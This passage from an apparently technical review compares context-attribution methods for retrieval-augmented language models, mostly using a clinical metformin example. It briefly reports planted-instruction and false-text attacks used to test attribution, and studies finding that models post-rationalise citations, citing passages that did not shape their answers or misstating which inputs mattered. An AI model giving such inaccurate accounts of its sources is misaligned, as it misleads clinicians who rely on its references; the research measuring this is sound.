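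Planted text provides a more independent test because the researcher knows in advance which source should rank first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles and kept the cases where the model followed them. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini and in 90 of 91 automatically generated attacks on the Llama model. These results are encouraging, but an instruction that takes over an answer is much easier to detect than a guideline that shifts the advice slightly.

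### Making each removal cheaper

*AttriBoT* still targets leave-one-out scores but reduces the computation needed. Liu and colleagues first store and reuse the model's intermediate values. A language model calculates these values for each token from that token and the ones before it, so removing the seventh passage leaves the values for the first six unchanged. Reusing them should halve the computation, though in practice the speed-up was about 1.6 times. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.

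The next shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs before individual sentences. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. The tester removes each paragraph in turn and keeps only the two with the largest effects, then removes each of the 20 remaining sentences in turn. The edited prompts contain 1,280 sentences in total, compared with 9,900 for removing each of the 100 sentences from the full context.

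This search can fail when guidelines overlap. If A and B are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph has almost no effect, so the first stage may discard both. If it keeps A and discards B, the second stage will give an effect of about 0.50 for A, compared with 0.02 in the original prompt.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the large model with smaller Llama models. They took answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how removing sentences changed the probability that the smaller models assigned to those answers. On questions that require several documents, the large model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. A tester can use the small model only to select candidates and then rescore them with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences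 included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

These correlations may not hold for well-known medical rules. A small model probably has less medical knowledge in its weights, so it could depend on passage A for a threshold that the large model can state without it. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and computes exact Shapley values on a nearest-neighbour lookup of the context instead of rerunning the language model, so its values describe the lookup.

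AttriBoT's combined shortcuts were more than 300 times faster than ordinary leave-one-out, and they scored the sources in about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how highly each method ranked the sources that stood out in the large model's own leave-one-out scores. By that standard, AttriBoT was more accurate than ContextCite for the same amount of computation, but ContextCite estimates a different quantity.

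### Searching in groups

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long context for the K texts that contributed most to the output. It divides the context into 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring ones and splits each of those in half. It repeats these steps until every remaining group is a single text. With 200 texts and K set to 5, the first round scores ten groups of 20, the second scores ten groups of 10, and the search ends after about six rounds. This requires at most 60 group scores instead of 200 individual ones, though each score may take several model runs.

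TracLLM can use Shapley values to score texts, but it averages only the largest added effects of each text, for example the top 20%. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over every order dilutes the score of a text that matters only when certain other texts are present, as with F and G.

Keeping only the largest values would raise the scores of A and B in the running examples from 0.26 to 0.50 each, and those of F and G from 0.375 to 0.70, making both pairs easier to find. However, the scores would no longer add up to the joint effect. A and B would total 1.00, while their joint effect is 0.52. This method also inflates the scores of irrelevant passages when the measurements are noisy, and it hides a passage such as D that usually makes the recommendation less likely. TracLLM can also combine several scoring methods by taking the highest score from any of them, which inflates the scores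 further.

These drawbacks matter less for the method's main purpose, finding the text responsible for an attack. In one test, TracLLM identified 89% of the false texts that attackers had inserted into the context. A hospital could use it to find the likely source of a wrong answer, and then measure that passage's effect with an ordinary removal test.

### Comparing whole distributions

Leave-one-out considers only the probabilities of the tokens in the original response. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They remove one sentence, feed the original response back in, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions at each position:

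JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the distribution with the sentence and Q is the distribution without it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log₂(P/M) weighted by P, or of log₂(Q/M) weighted by Q. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. A sentence's score is the sum of these results over all positions in the response.

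Suppose the only possible next words are "not" and "reasonable". Their probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06 with a passage, and 0.70 and 0.30 without it. The divergence is about 0.08 bits. It would be the same if the passage had lowered the probability of "not" from 0.94 to 0.70, so the score doesn't show whether the passage favoured or opposed the recommendation. A clinical tester would need the signed effect as well. The score also rises when probability merely moves between synonyms.

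Li and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over the methods they compared it with, including ContextCite, and ran up to three times as fast. They counted a method as accurate if the sentence it ranked highest was one the dataset marks as containing the answer. This measures whether a sentence supports the answer, so it doesn't show that the divergence is better at detecting which sentences influenced the model.

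The speed comparison is also less favourable to the method than it looks. The method takes one run per sentence, and the contexts in the paper's longest dataset average 94 sentences. The paper's formula for ContextCite's computation squares the number of runs, which assumes that each of 256 runs reads 256 sentences. Each run actually reads about half the context, so ContextCite with 256 runs would take about 1.4 times as much computation as the method on these contexts, rather than the 7.5 times that the formula gives. With 32 runs, it would take about a sixth as much.

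Li and colleagues suggest labelling an answer "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model either answered from its weights or received irrelevant passages. Overlapping passages can also produce these low scores, so a tester should remove A and B together before concluding that the guidelines did not influence the metformin answer.

### Attention as a signal to check

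Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them while it generates the answer. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used them in *From Attribution to Abstention* to trace clinical summaries to their sources. For each generated token, they averaged the attention to every source token across the whole model, added up the averages within each source sentence, and assigned the token to the sentence with the highest total. A summary sentence then cites any source that enough of its tokens were assigned to. They also used the strength of the attention to give each summary sentence a "groundedness" score.

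They tested this on 1,662 conversations between doctors and patients and 1,603 radiology reports. On text sources, the citations scored 88 to 97 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of citations that are correct with the share of correct sources found. Models asked to name their own sources scored 29 to 42, and random citations scored 27 to 31. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, determined the correct citations by judging which source sentences supported each statement, so these figures again measure support. Yan and colleagues describe attention-based attribution as "correlational, not causal".

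The groundedness score detected statements without full support much better for HuatuoGPT, a model with medical training, than for the general-purpose Qwen3. The AUROC was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT and 0.59 for Qwen3, where guessing gives 0.5. For HuatuoGPT, withholding the 20% of statements with the lowest scores raised the share with full support from 61.7% to 72.6%, but about 660 of the 1,150 statements without full support would still reach the clinician.

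Attention may also be a better guide to influence in summarisation than in guideline advice. A model can't have learned a patient's complaint in training, so an accurate summary has to come from the conversation. In the metformin example, the model might attend strongly to passage A while reproducing a rule it had learned in training.

How well attention estimates influence depends on the model for general questions too. In the ContextCite experiments, attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama but poorly with Phi-3-mini. Before using attention in a live tool, a tester should check it against removal on that tool's model. For a sample of answers, the tester could remove the passage with the most attention in one run and a passage of similar length with little attention in another. If the two removals have similar effects, attention is not a useful guide to influence for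 that model.

In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) compare each token's distribution with and without the entire context to find the words that depend on it. They then use gradients to trace those words to particular documents. They acknowledge that removing every possible combination would reflect the model's behaviour most faithfully, but consider it impractical for long contexts.

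### What each method requires

| Method | Runs for a context of n sources | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | Probabilities for a response that the tester supplies |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | The same |
| TracLLM | Depends on K and the scoring method | The same, when it scores by removal |
| Jensen-Shannon method | n + 1 | Probabilities of all possible tokens at each position |
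| AttriBoT | Fewer or cheaper than leave-one-out | Control of the software for caching; an open model from the same family for the small substitute |
| Attention | None beyond the original answer | The model's internal values |
| Repeated answers with a coded decision | Many for each version of the prompt | Control of the prompt only |

Some services return probabilities only for tokens the model generates. The tester then can't score the original response, but can still read the probability of a coded decision. If the service returns no probabilities, testing random subsets of the passages can still reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the tester collects 400 coded decisions on the metformin case, each from a new random subset of A to D. Each passage is present in about 200 runs and absent from about 200, so every run provides information on all four. If about 70% of decisions are "do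 not start", the 95% interval for each passage's average effect is about ±0.09. Leave-one-out would take 1,000 runs for similar precision, with 200 for each of the five versions of the prompt, although it estimates each passage's effect in the full prompt rather than its average effect over subsets.

Even this requires control over which passages enter the prompt. A clinician who uses a closed commercial tool usually sees only the question box, the answer and the references. They can repeat the question to see how much the advice varies, and check whether the references exist and support the advice. They could also give the cited passages to an open model and run removal tests there, but the results would apply only to that model. The developer of the commercial tool has to run the tests, or let an outside tester exclude chosen passages, to measure influence in that tool.

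## Guidance the model already knows

When passages A and B both state a rule, such as the metformin rule, removing them together shows how much it influenced the answer. But if the model also learned the rule in training, removing every passage that states it may hardly change the advice.

### What a low score can mean

In the earlier example, the probability of "do not start" was 0.92 with A and B and 0.40 without them, so the model depended heavily on the passages. Suppose the hospital sends the same prompts to a newer model that learned the rule in training. The probability is again 0.92 with A and B, but 0.90 without them. Removing both passages now lowers the probability by 0.02 instead of 0.52.

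This small effect is correct because, in this prompt and with this model, the two passages made the advice only slightly more likely. They still support the advice as well as before, and a clinician who clicked on the reference would find the right rule.

A passage on how to store metformin tablets would also have an effect close to zero, in its case because it is irrelevant. The score can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one the model already knows, and extra runs don't help much. Excluding zero from the 95% interval would take roughly 1,600 runs of each version, and the tester would then know that the effect was real, but not why it was small.

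If a model gives the right advice 90% of the time without the retrieved passages, they can raise that probability by at most 0.10. Removal scores will therefore tend to be low for the rules a model knows best. A developer who deleted low-scoring passages to shorten the prompt might remove text that clinicians need to check the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* also points out this risk.

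### Four methods before and after training

That paper measures the problem by teaching models the content of some passages and comparing the scores before and after. It covers ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which score passages by removing them, and TokenShapley, which uses a lookup of the context.

The test set has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three passages come from a collection the researchers used to train the models further, and three from a collection they kept out of this training. They picked passages that GPT-4o rated as relevant to the question, shuffled them, and had GPT-4o join them into one readable document. After the training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 76.6% of questions correctly without any passages, up from 42.2%. Accuracy for a Qwen3 model of the same size rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

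The researchers then compared each method's ranking of the six passages on the original model with its ranking on the trained one. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings. It measures the share of passages that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on. It then averages these shares with weights that start at 1/2 and halve each time, so agreement on first place counts most.

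| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The agreement is weaker than these figures suggest, because two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. The lowest results are barely above that, and the highest is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The scores from the three removal methods also fell after training, as expected if the models no longer relied on the passages, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. Any further training might change the rankings somewhat, so a model trained on unrelated text would be a useful comparison.

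The second experiment tested whether the scores could identify which passages the model already knew. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, the researchers labelled a passage as a contribution from the context if it had at least a sixth of the total positive score, and otherwise as knowledge in the weights. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the label also depended on how well the model could produce the response without context. Half of the passages belonged to each category, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52. Results were near chance at every possible cut-off, so a badly chosen one doesn't explain the poor results.

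The design may make the task harder than necessary. The researchers kept only questions that the trained model answered correctly without passages and the original model did not. On those questions, removing any of the six passages may have almost no effect, and dividing six tiny numbers by their total mostly magnifies noise. The correct labels also record which collection a passage came from rather than whether it influenced the answer. If a passage from the untrained collection had no influence, the benchmark would count an accurate score of zero as an error.

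Even so, the result agrees with *Cited but Unused*, which used a different design and found that leave-one-out scores separated the two sources of knowledge only slightly better than chance.

### Whether the methods are at fault

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* argues that a faithful method should rank a passage the same way whether or not the model has learned its content. The argument depends on distinguishing a passage's text from the knowledge it carries. On this view, the knowledge in passage A contributed to the answer both in the model that had learned it and in the one that hadn't, so a method that scores A high for one and low for the other has missed a contribution.

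But the methods measure what happens when the text is removed, and that differs between the two models. A method that gave A the same score in both would be wrong about at least one of them. The paper's own definition calls a passage necessary if removing it makes the answer incorrect, so A is not necessary for a model that knows the rule and still answers correctly without it. The paper avoids this conflict by measuring necessity only on the original models, before the extra training.

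The low scores seem to be correct, but they measure something narrower than many users have in mind. A hospital can use the 0.02 as it stands to judge whether the tool's advice would change without A and B, but to decide whether A belongs in the reference list, it needs to check whether A supports the advice. Using one number for both purposes is a mistake. The paper gives the example of SelfCite, a method that rewards a model during training for citations with large removal effects. Such a reward could discourage a model from citing guidelines for the rules it knows best.

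Neither measure shows whether the rule in this particular answer came from the passage or from the model's weights.

### Looking for traces inside the model

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked in the model's internal values for evidence of whether it had read an answer in the supplied text or recalled it from training. This is harder than detecting a conflict between the two sources, where the answer visibly contradicts one of them, because reading and recall can produce identical text.

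Their method runs the model with and without a document and compares the internal values at the last token, layer by layer. It reduces the difference at each selected layer to one number, and a simple classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data. They tested it on nine models, with 250 short Wikipedia passages for each. Half of the passages came from before March 2017, so they would have been in the training data, and half came from after February 2018.

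The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods that used only the probability of the passage's text. Adding measures based on the generated output made almost no difference, so nearly all of the useful signal was internal.

The classifier detects whether a document was in the training data, not whether the model drew on that training for its answer. Yu and colleagues state that their method doesn't certify the source of an individual output. A model trained on a document may be able to recall it, but may still take its answer from the copy in the prompt. For passage A, the classifier would add little, since a tester can safely assume that most models were trained on a US drug label from 2016. A document's absence from the training data doesn't show that the model relied on the prompt, either. A guideline published last month can't have been in an older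 model's training data, but if it restates an old rule, the model may have learned that rule from another source.

It is also somewhat unclear what the signal represents. The two groups of passages come from different years, so the classifier may partly respond to how recent a subject is. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUROC by no more than 0.06, which rules out some explanations, but the passages were still not matched by date. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the signal collapsed. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to groups of layers, the classifier became less accurate, in some cases drastically. They call this causal evidence, but they measured the effect on the classifier's accuracy, not on the model's answer.

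### The no-passage baseline

A simpler check is to ask the model the same question without any passages. Suppose the older model then gives "do not start" a probability of 0.35 and the newer one gives it 0.89. The newer model can evidently give this advice without the passages.

The baseline helps to interpret a low score. If removing A and B has almost no effect and the baseline is high, the model could have relied on its weights. If the baseline is low instead, something else in the prompt is producing the advice, perhaps another copy of the rule that the tester overlooked. The baseline can't distinguish a well-known rule from an irrelevant passage, so someone still has to read the passage and judge whether it supports the advice. The baseline also shows only what the model can do without passages, and it may have worked differently with them.

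Both conditions should use the same instructions where possible, because Fasolino found that telling a model to use only the context can itself make it abstain.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions based on the German guideline for cancer of the oral cavity and put them to five models, with and without five retrieved passages from the guideline, using the same instructions both times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, and marked hallucinations, meaning invented details or claims that contradict the reference or established knowledge.

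| Model | Accuracy without passages | Accuracy with passages | Gain (95% interval) | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
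| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |

The pooled gain was 0.64 points, and most of it came from the weaker models. This is what one would expect if DeepSeek and GPT-5 already knew much of the guideline. However, a model that starts at 4.18 on a five-point scale has little room to improve, and Vollmer and colleagues caution that this may explain part of the pattern.

They tried 25 more questions from the same guideline. DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64, with both intervals above zero. A strong model may therefore have learned some recommendations in a guideline but not others, so a tester needs a baseline for each question rather than a single judgment about each model.

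Retrieval can improve overall accuracy only slightly but still have a large effect on the details of an answer. For GPT-5, it cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 28% to 4%. In the metformin case, the newer model might give the correct decision with or without A and B but invent a monitoring interval when it has no passages. A test that coded only "start" or "do not start" would not detect the invented interval.

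The ratings may be biased, as Vollmer and colleagues discuss at length. Three surgeons also rated the answers without being told which ones had used the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their ratings showed a similar gain of 0.61, which may partly reflect their expectations. Claude's ratings agreed closely with the surgeons' ratings, so they may have the same bias. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because retrieval shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264.

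### Old recommendations and misapplied ones

Knowledge in the weights may also be out of date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive editions of guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Without retrieved text, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%.

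Guan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date its training data ends. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in the training data because fewer documents have cited them yet. A tester therefore can't tell from a guideline's date whether the model knows it.

When asked what an older edition had recommended, with its year named in the question, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. In another test, Guan and colleagues asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline at that time. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. The models seem to have learned many recommendations without reliably learning when each one applied.

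Removal tests should work best where a recommendation has changed. Suppose a new label allows clinicians to start metformin at an eGFR of 38, but the model learned only the old rule in training. The probability of "do not start" might be 0.10 with the new label in the prompt and 0.89 without it, because the model would then rely on the old rule. The effect would be large because the label contradicts what the model learned.

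Retrieval doesn't always resolve such conflicts. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search tools, the change in accuracy on current recommendations ranged from −3.2 to +5.6 percentage points, while accuracy on superseded ones rose by 2.2 to 14.1 points. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the tools returned the correct guideline along with other documents, and the model answered incorrectly. They attribute the error to conflicting information in the prompt.

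A low score can also occur because the model fails to apply a passage it needs. In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could follow cancer guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. These guidelines are decision trees in which each branch depends on a fact such as the stage of the disease or an earlier treatment. The researchers used 55 trees to produce 7,747 questions about the next step in a patient's care. Among models tested without the guideline, GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 64.4% correct.

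Putting the relevant tree in the prompt helped most models. The medical model Meditron-70B's score rose from 23% to 46% on a measure that gives more weight to questions with more options. In one example, a boy with a bone cancer called Ewing sarcoma had lung metastases that disappeared after treatment. GPT-4.1 recommended continuing chemotherapy with palliative surgery when it didn't have the tree, but with the tree it followed the branches to the correct answer, to consider irradiating both lungs.

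But even with the tree in the prompt, the best model answered only 78.3% of questions correctly, although the answer options came from that same tree. It chose the wrong step in more than one question in five despite having the right guidance. Removing the guidance in such a case might change nothing, and the tester could easily conclude that the model already knew it or that the passage was irrelevant, when the model had failed to apply it. Most of the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

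Li and colleagues also trained several models on the trees instead of putting them in the prompt. Most improved only slightly, so training a model on a guideline evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can apply it.

### Changing what a passage says

When removing a passage has little effect because the model already knows the rule, the tester can use an altered-passage test. The tester changes the passage's medical content to contradict what the model learned in training, leaves the rest of the prompt the same, and checks whether the answer changes to match. Fasolino's tampering experiment used the same method, with text changed to place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid.

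For the metformin case, the tester could rewrite A to state that clinicians may start metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, and change B to match. Editing only A would make the two contradict each other, so the result would show how the model handles conflicting sources. The edited passages should keep their titles, positions and approximate lengths so that a change in the advice can't come from a missing source or a shorter prompt, which are two of the problems with removal. A second version that rewords A and B without changing their meaning would show how much rewording alone affects the advice.

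The next table gives the probability of "do not start" for three invented models. All three give the same advice in response to the original prompt.

| Prompt | Doesn't know the rule | Knows the rule and follows the edit | Knows the rule and resists the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original A and B, with C and D | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| C and D only | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No passages | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
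| A and B edited to permit starting, with C and D | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Removing the passages distinguishes the model that doesn't know the rule from the other two, and editing them distinguishes those two from each other. In the middle column, the model follows the edited passages over what it learned in training. In the last column, it relies on its training instead, so a hospital using this tool to apply a revised guideline might get the old advice.

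A smaller edit can be more informative than a complete reversal. Suppose the tester changes the upper limit in A and B from 45 to 41. If the answer then states a limit of 41, the number almost certainly came from the passages, because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. The decision would stay the same, since the patient's eGFR of 38 is still below the limit.

### What the edit does not show about the original answer

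In the middle column, the edit lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.15, a change of 0.77. Removing the original passages accounts for only 0.02 of this. The other 0.75 comes from adding a false version of the rule, which was never in the clinician's prompt. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model took its original advice from A and B.

Two different models could produce the numbers in that column. One takes the rule from the passages whenever they contain it and uses its weights only as a backup. The other answers from its weights and uses the passages only when they contradict what it has learned. Both give 0.92, 0.90 and 0.15, although the original passages were the source of the advice only in the first model. The test shows that passages can determine the answer in this prompt, but not that the original ones did.

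Advice that stays the same after the edit is also ambiguous, though less so. In the last column, the advice most likely came from the weights, because it did not change when the passages stated the opposite. The model might still have used the original label and disregarded the edited one as implausible. Trying several edits, from a slight change in the threshold to a complete reversal, would show whether the model disregards all changes or only the unlikely ones.

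### Following false medical evidence

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) studies how far models will follow altered medical evidence. It starts from 203 questions based on Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical research. Each question comes with reports of the relevant trials and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another.

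They then replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas or heroin. This gave 809 altered records. Nine models answered the questions with and without the trials, and could always choose "uncertain".

Without the trials, a no-passage baseline, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the trials, they mostly reached the conclusion that the evidence supported, much as they did for real treatments. Telling the models to be sceptical helped little, and replacing the real treatment still raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the models' written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong.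 One model objected that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment, but another interpreted a SIM card as some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material.

Part of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions begin with phrases such as "Given these studies", and a reader can correctly report that a set of studies found a benefit without believing them. Trusting the evidence is also the only sensible response to a made-up word, since it could be the name of a new drug. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the context they receive, and they don't claim to know where the limit should be. They object that the models answered confidently and without warning, even when the evidence was absurd or dangerous.

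They also tried two remedies on two smaller models. In one, another language model flagged implausible evidence in the prompt. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and was then given that answer alongside the trials. Both remedies made the models somewhat more likely to detect a problem, but the models usually still followed the evidence.

These results make a successful edit weaker evidence about the original answer. A model that accepts trials of mustard gas can be expected to accept a drug label with a changed threshold too, so the tester learns little from the edit about how the model used the real label.

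A strong response to edited passages can be good or bad. A hospital wants its tool to follow a revised guideline even when the model learned the old one in training. But the tool could also follow an obsolete edition left in the library, or a scanned label that has lost the word "not". A model that resists the edit would protect the patient from such an error, but it might also ignore a genuine revision. A tester could check whether the tool follows a plausible edit, such as lowering the minimum eGFR for starting metformin from 45 to 35, but flags a dangerous one, such as permitting it at an eGFR of 10, as a safe tool should.

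## Whether cited passages are the ones that mattered

A clinician sees the references but not how much each passage affected the answer, which is measured by removing or altering the passage. Several research groups have compared the passages a model cites, or the reasons it gives, with the effects they measured by changing the prompt. The two agreed only partly at best, usually more than chance would predict but not enough for a citation to replace a removal test. Most of these experiments used general questions, and only a few were about medicine.

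### Planting an answer's words in another passage

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the search returned the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Most citation evaluations check only for support, so a post-rationalised citation, which the model adds to an answer that came from its weights, can pass.

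This definition implies that if a citation reflects where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text to the prompt shouldn't change the citation while the statement stays the same. The researchers tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They used questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages per question. The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a cited statement, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement.

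| Passage that received the planted words | Questions | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the answer did not cite | 702 | 57% |
| Passage that the answer cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations. That figure is the share of reruns in which the model cited the planted text, for the kind of passage most likely to attract a citation. It is not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that don't reflect its sources. The percentages also seem to cover only the reruns in which the original statement reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of the total, because the 12% for random passages is 116 out of 936, not out of 1,344. Over all the reruns, 57% would be between 36% and 40%.

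Suppose the answer in the metformin case reads "Starting metformin is not recommended at this eGFR" and cites passage A. The tester adds the words "metformin is not recommended" to a passage on storing tablets. If the model then cites the storage passage instead, it probably chose the citation by matching words. But this wouldn't show whether A had influenced the recommendation, since A was in the prompt both times. The test can also miss post-rationalised citations. If the model took the rule from its weights, cited A because A agrees, and still cited A after the words were added, the tester would count the citation as sound.

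In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and four sets of questions. They planted four consecutive words from each claim and told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

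They also ran a control with the same prompt minus the planted words. Their main measure uses passages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Removing the planted words from such a passage restores the original prompt, so the control rate should be zero, and it was zero across all 1,987 cases.

| Questions | Model cited the planted passage | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% (10.4 to 17.8) |
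| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% (6.2 to 12.0) |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% (11.8 to 18.2) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% (1.8 to 3.9) |

They give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they call exploratory because they had not planned to pool the datasets. The counts in the table add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%, so the 10.7% must come from weighting the datasets in some other way.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. The researchers picked such passages, so the model cited them in 100% of runs without the planted words. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of runs when any citation counted, and in 11% to 20% when only citations for the planted claim counted. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so counting unrelated citations probably doesn't account for their 55%.

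On Natural Questions, which both studies used, the results are close for random passages (12% and 10.8%) but differ widely for relevant, uncited ones (57% and 14.0%). Khan and Bhuyan scored every rerun, including those in which the planted words did not reappear, but this explains only part of the gap. The citation format probably explains more, though neither study tested it. Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it can add a doctored passage alongside the original reference, whereas the Qwen model had to drop the original to cite the doctored passage. Command R+ also predicts which documents are relevant before it answers, which would screen out random passages but let relevant ones through.

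Neither study gives a rate for clinical tools. Both used doctored prompts and mostly short factual questions. With the same model and prompt, Khan and Bhuyan found a rate five times as high on one dataset as on another, so a rate from Wikipedia questions is a poor predictor of the rate for guidelines. They also acknowledge another explanation for the cases they flagged, which is that a model told to answer only from the passages might cite the doctored one because it contains the planted words. For example, the storage passage with "metformin is not recommended" added to it does contain a version of the advice. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

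### Asking the model what mattered

One can also ask the model which document mattered most. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (January 2026), Naphade tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 disputed yes-or-no questions, from a collection that includes whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question came with about nine web documents, some arguing for yes and others for no. Given all the documents for a question, the model named the one that "would be most impactful if removed". Naphade also removed each document in turn and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed. On 26% of the questions, the model named the document whose removal changed that probability most.

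A random guess among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so the replies contained some information. With 200 questions, a 95% interval runs from about 20% to 32%. The test is strict because it counts naming the second most influential document as a failure. It also differs from citing, because a good citation identifies the document that best supports the answer.

The leave-one-out ranking may be unreliable. Across the whole collection, the documents raised the model's average probability of "yes" only from 0.681 to 0.688. Larger shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but if many single effects were tiny, small differences would often decide which document ranked first. Leave-one-out also understates the influence of repeated arguments, as it did for passages A and B. In another of Naphade's experiments, paraphrases of a single document changed Llama's answer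 more often than distinct documents did (69.8% of cases compared with 62.9%).

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (September 2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues tested newer models and studied the features of a case instead of documents. In one task, the model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisers using 18 facts, such as age, income and goals. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt with three or four risky elements. Each time, the model also named three features as the biggest influences on its output.

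To measure necessity, the researchers changed or removed one feature and recorded how often the output changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature, hid or removed the others, and recorded how often the output stayed the same. The figures below are averages over three Claude models, one Gemini model and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

| | Matching advisers | Rating prompts |
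|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

For the adviser task, the last two rows compare the strongest of 15 unnamed features with the weakest of three named ones. A model that named three features at random would almost always fail this comparison, so 58% is much better than guessing. Even so, changing the strongest unnamed feature changed the recommended adviser about 70% of the time on average, nearly as often as changing the feature the model ranked first (73%).

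As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of adviser answers that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% to 40%. The order of the named features did not improve as steadily.

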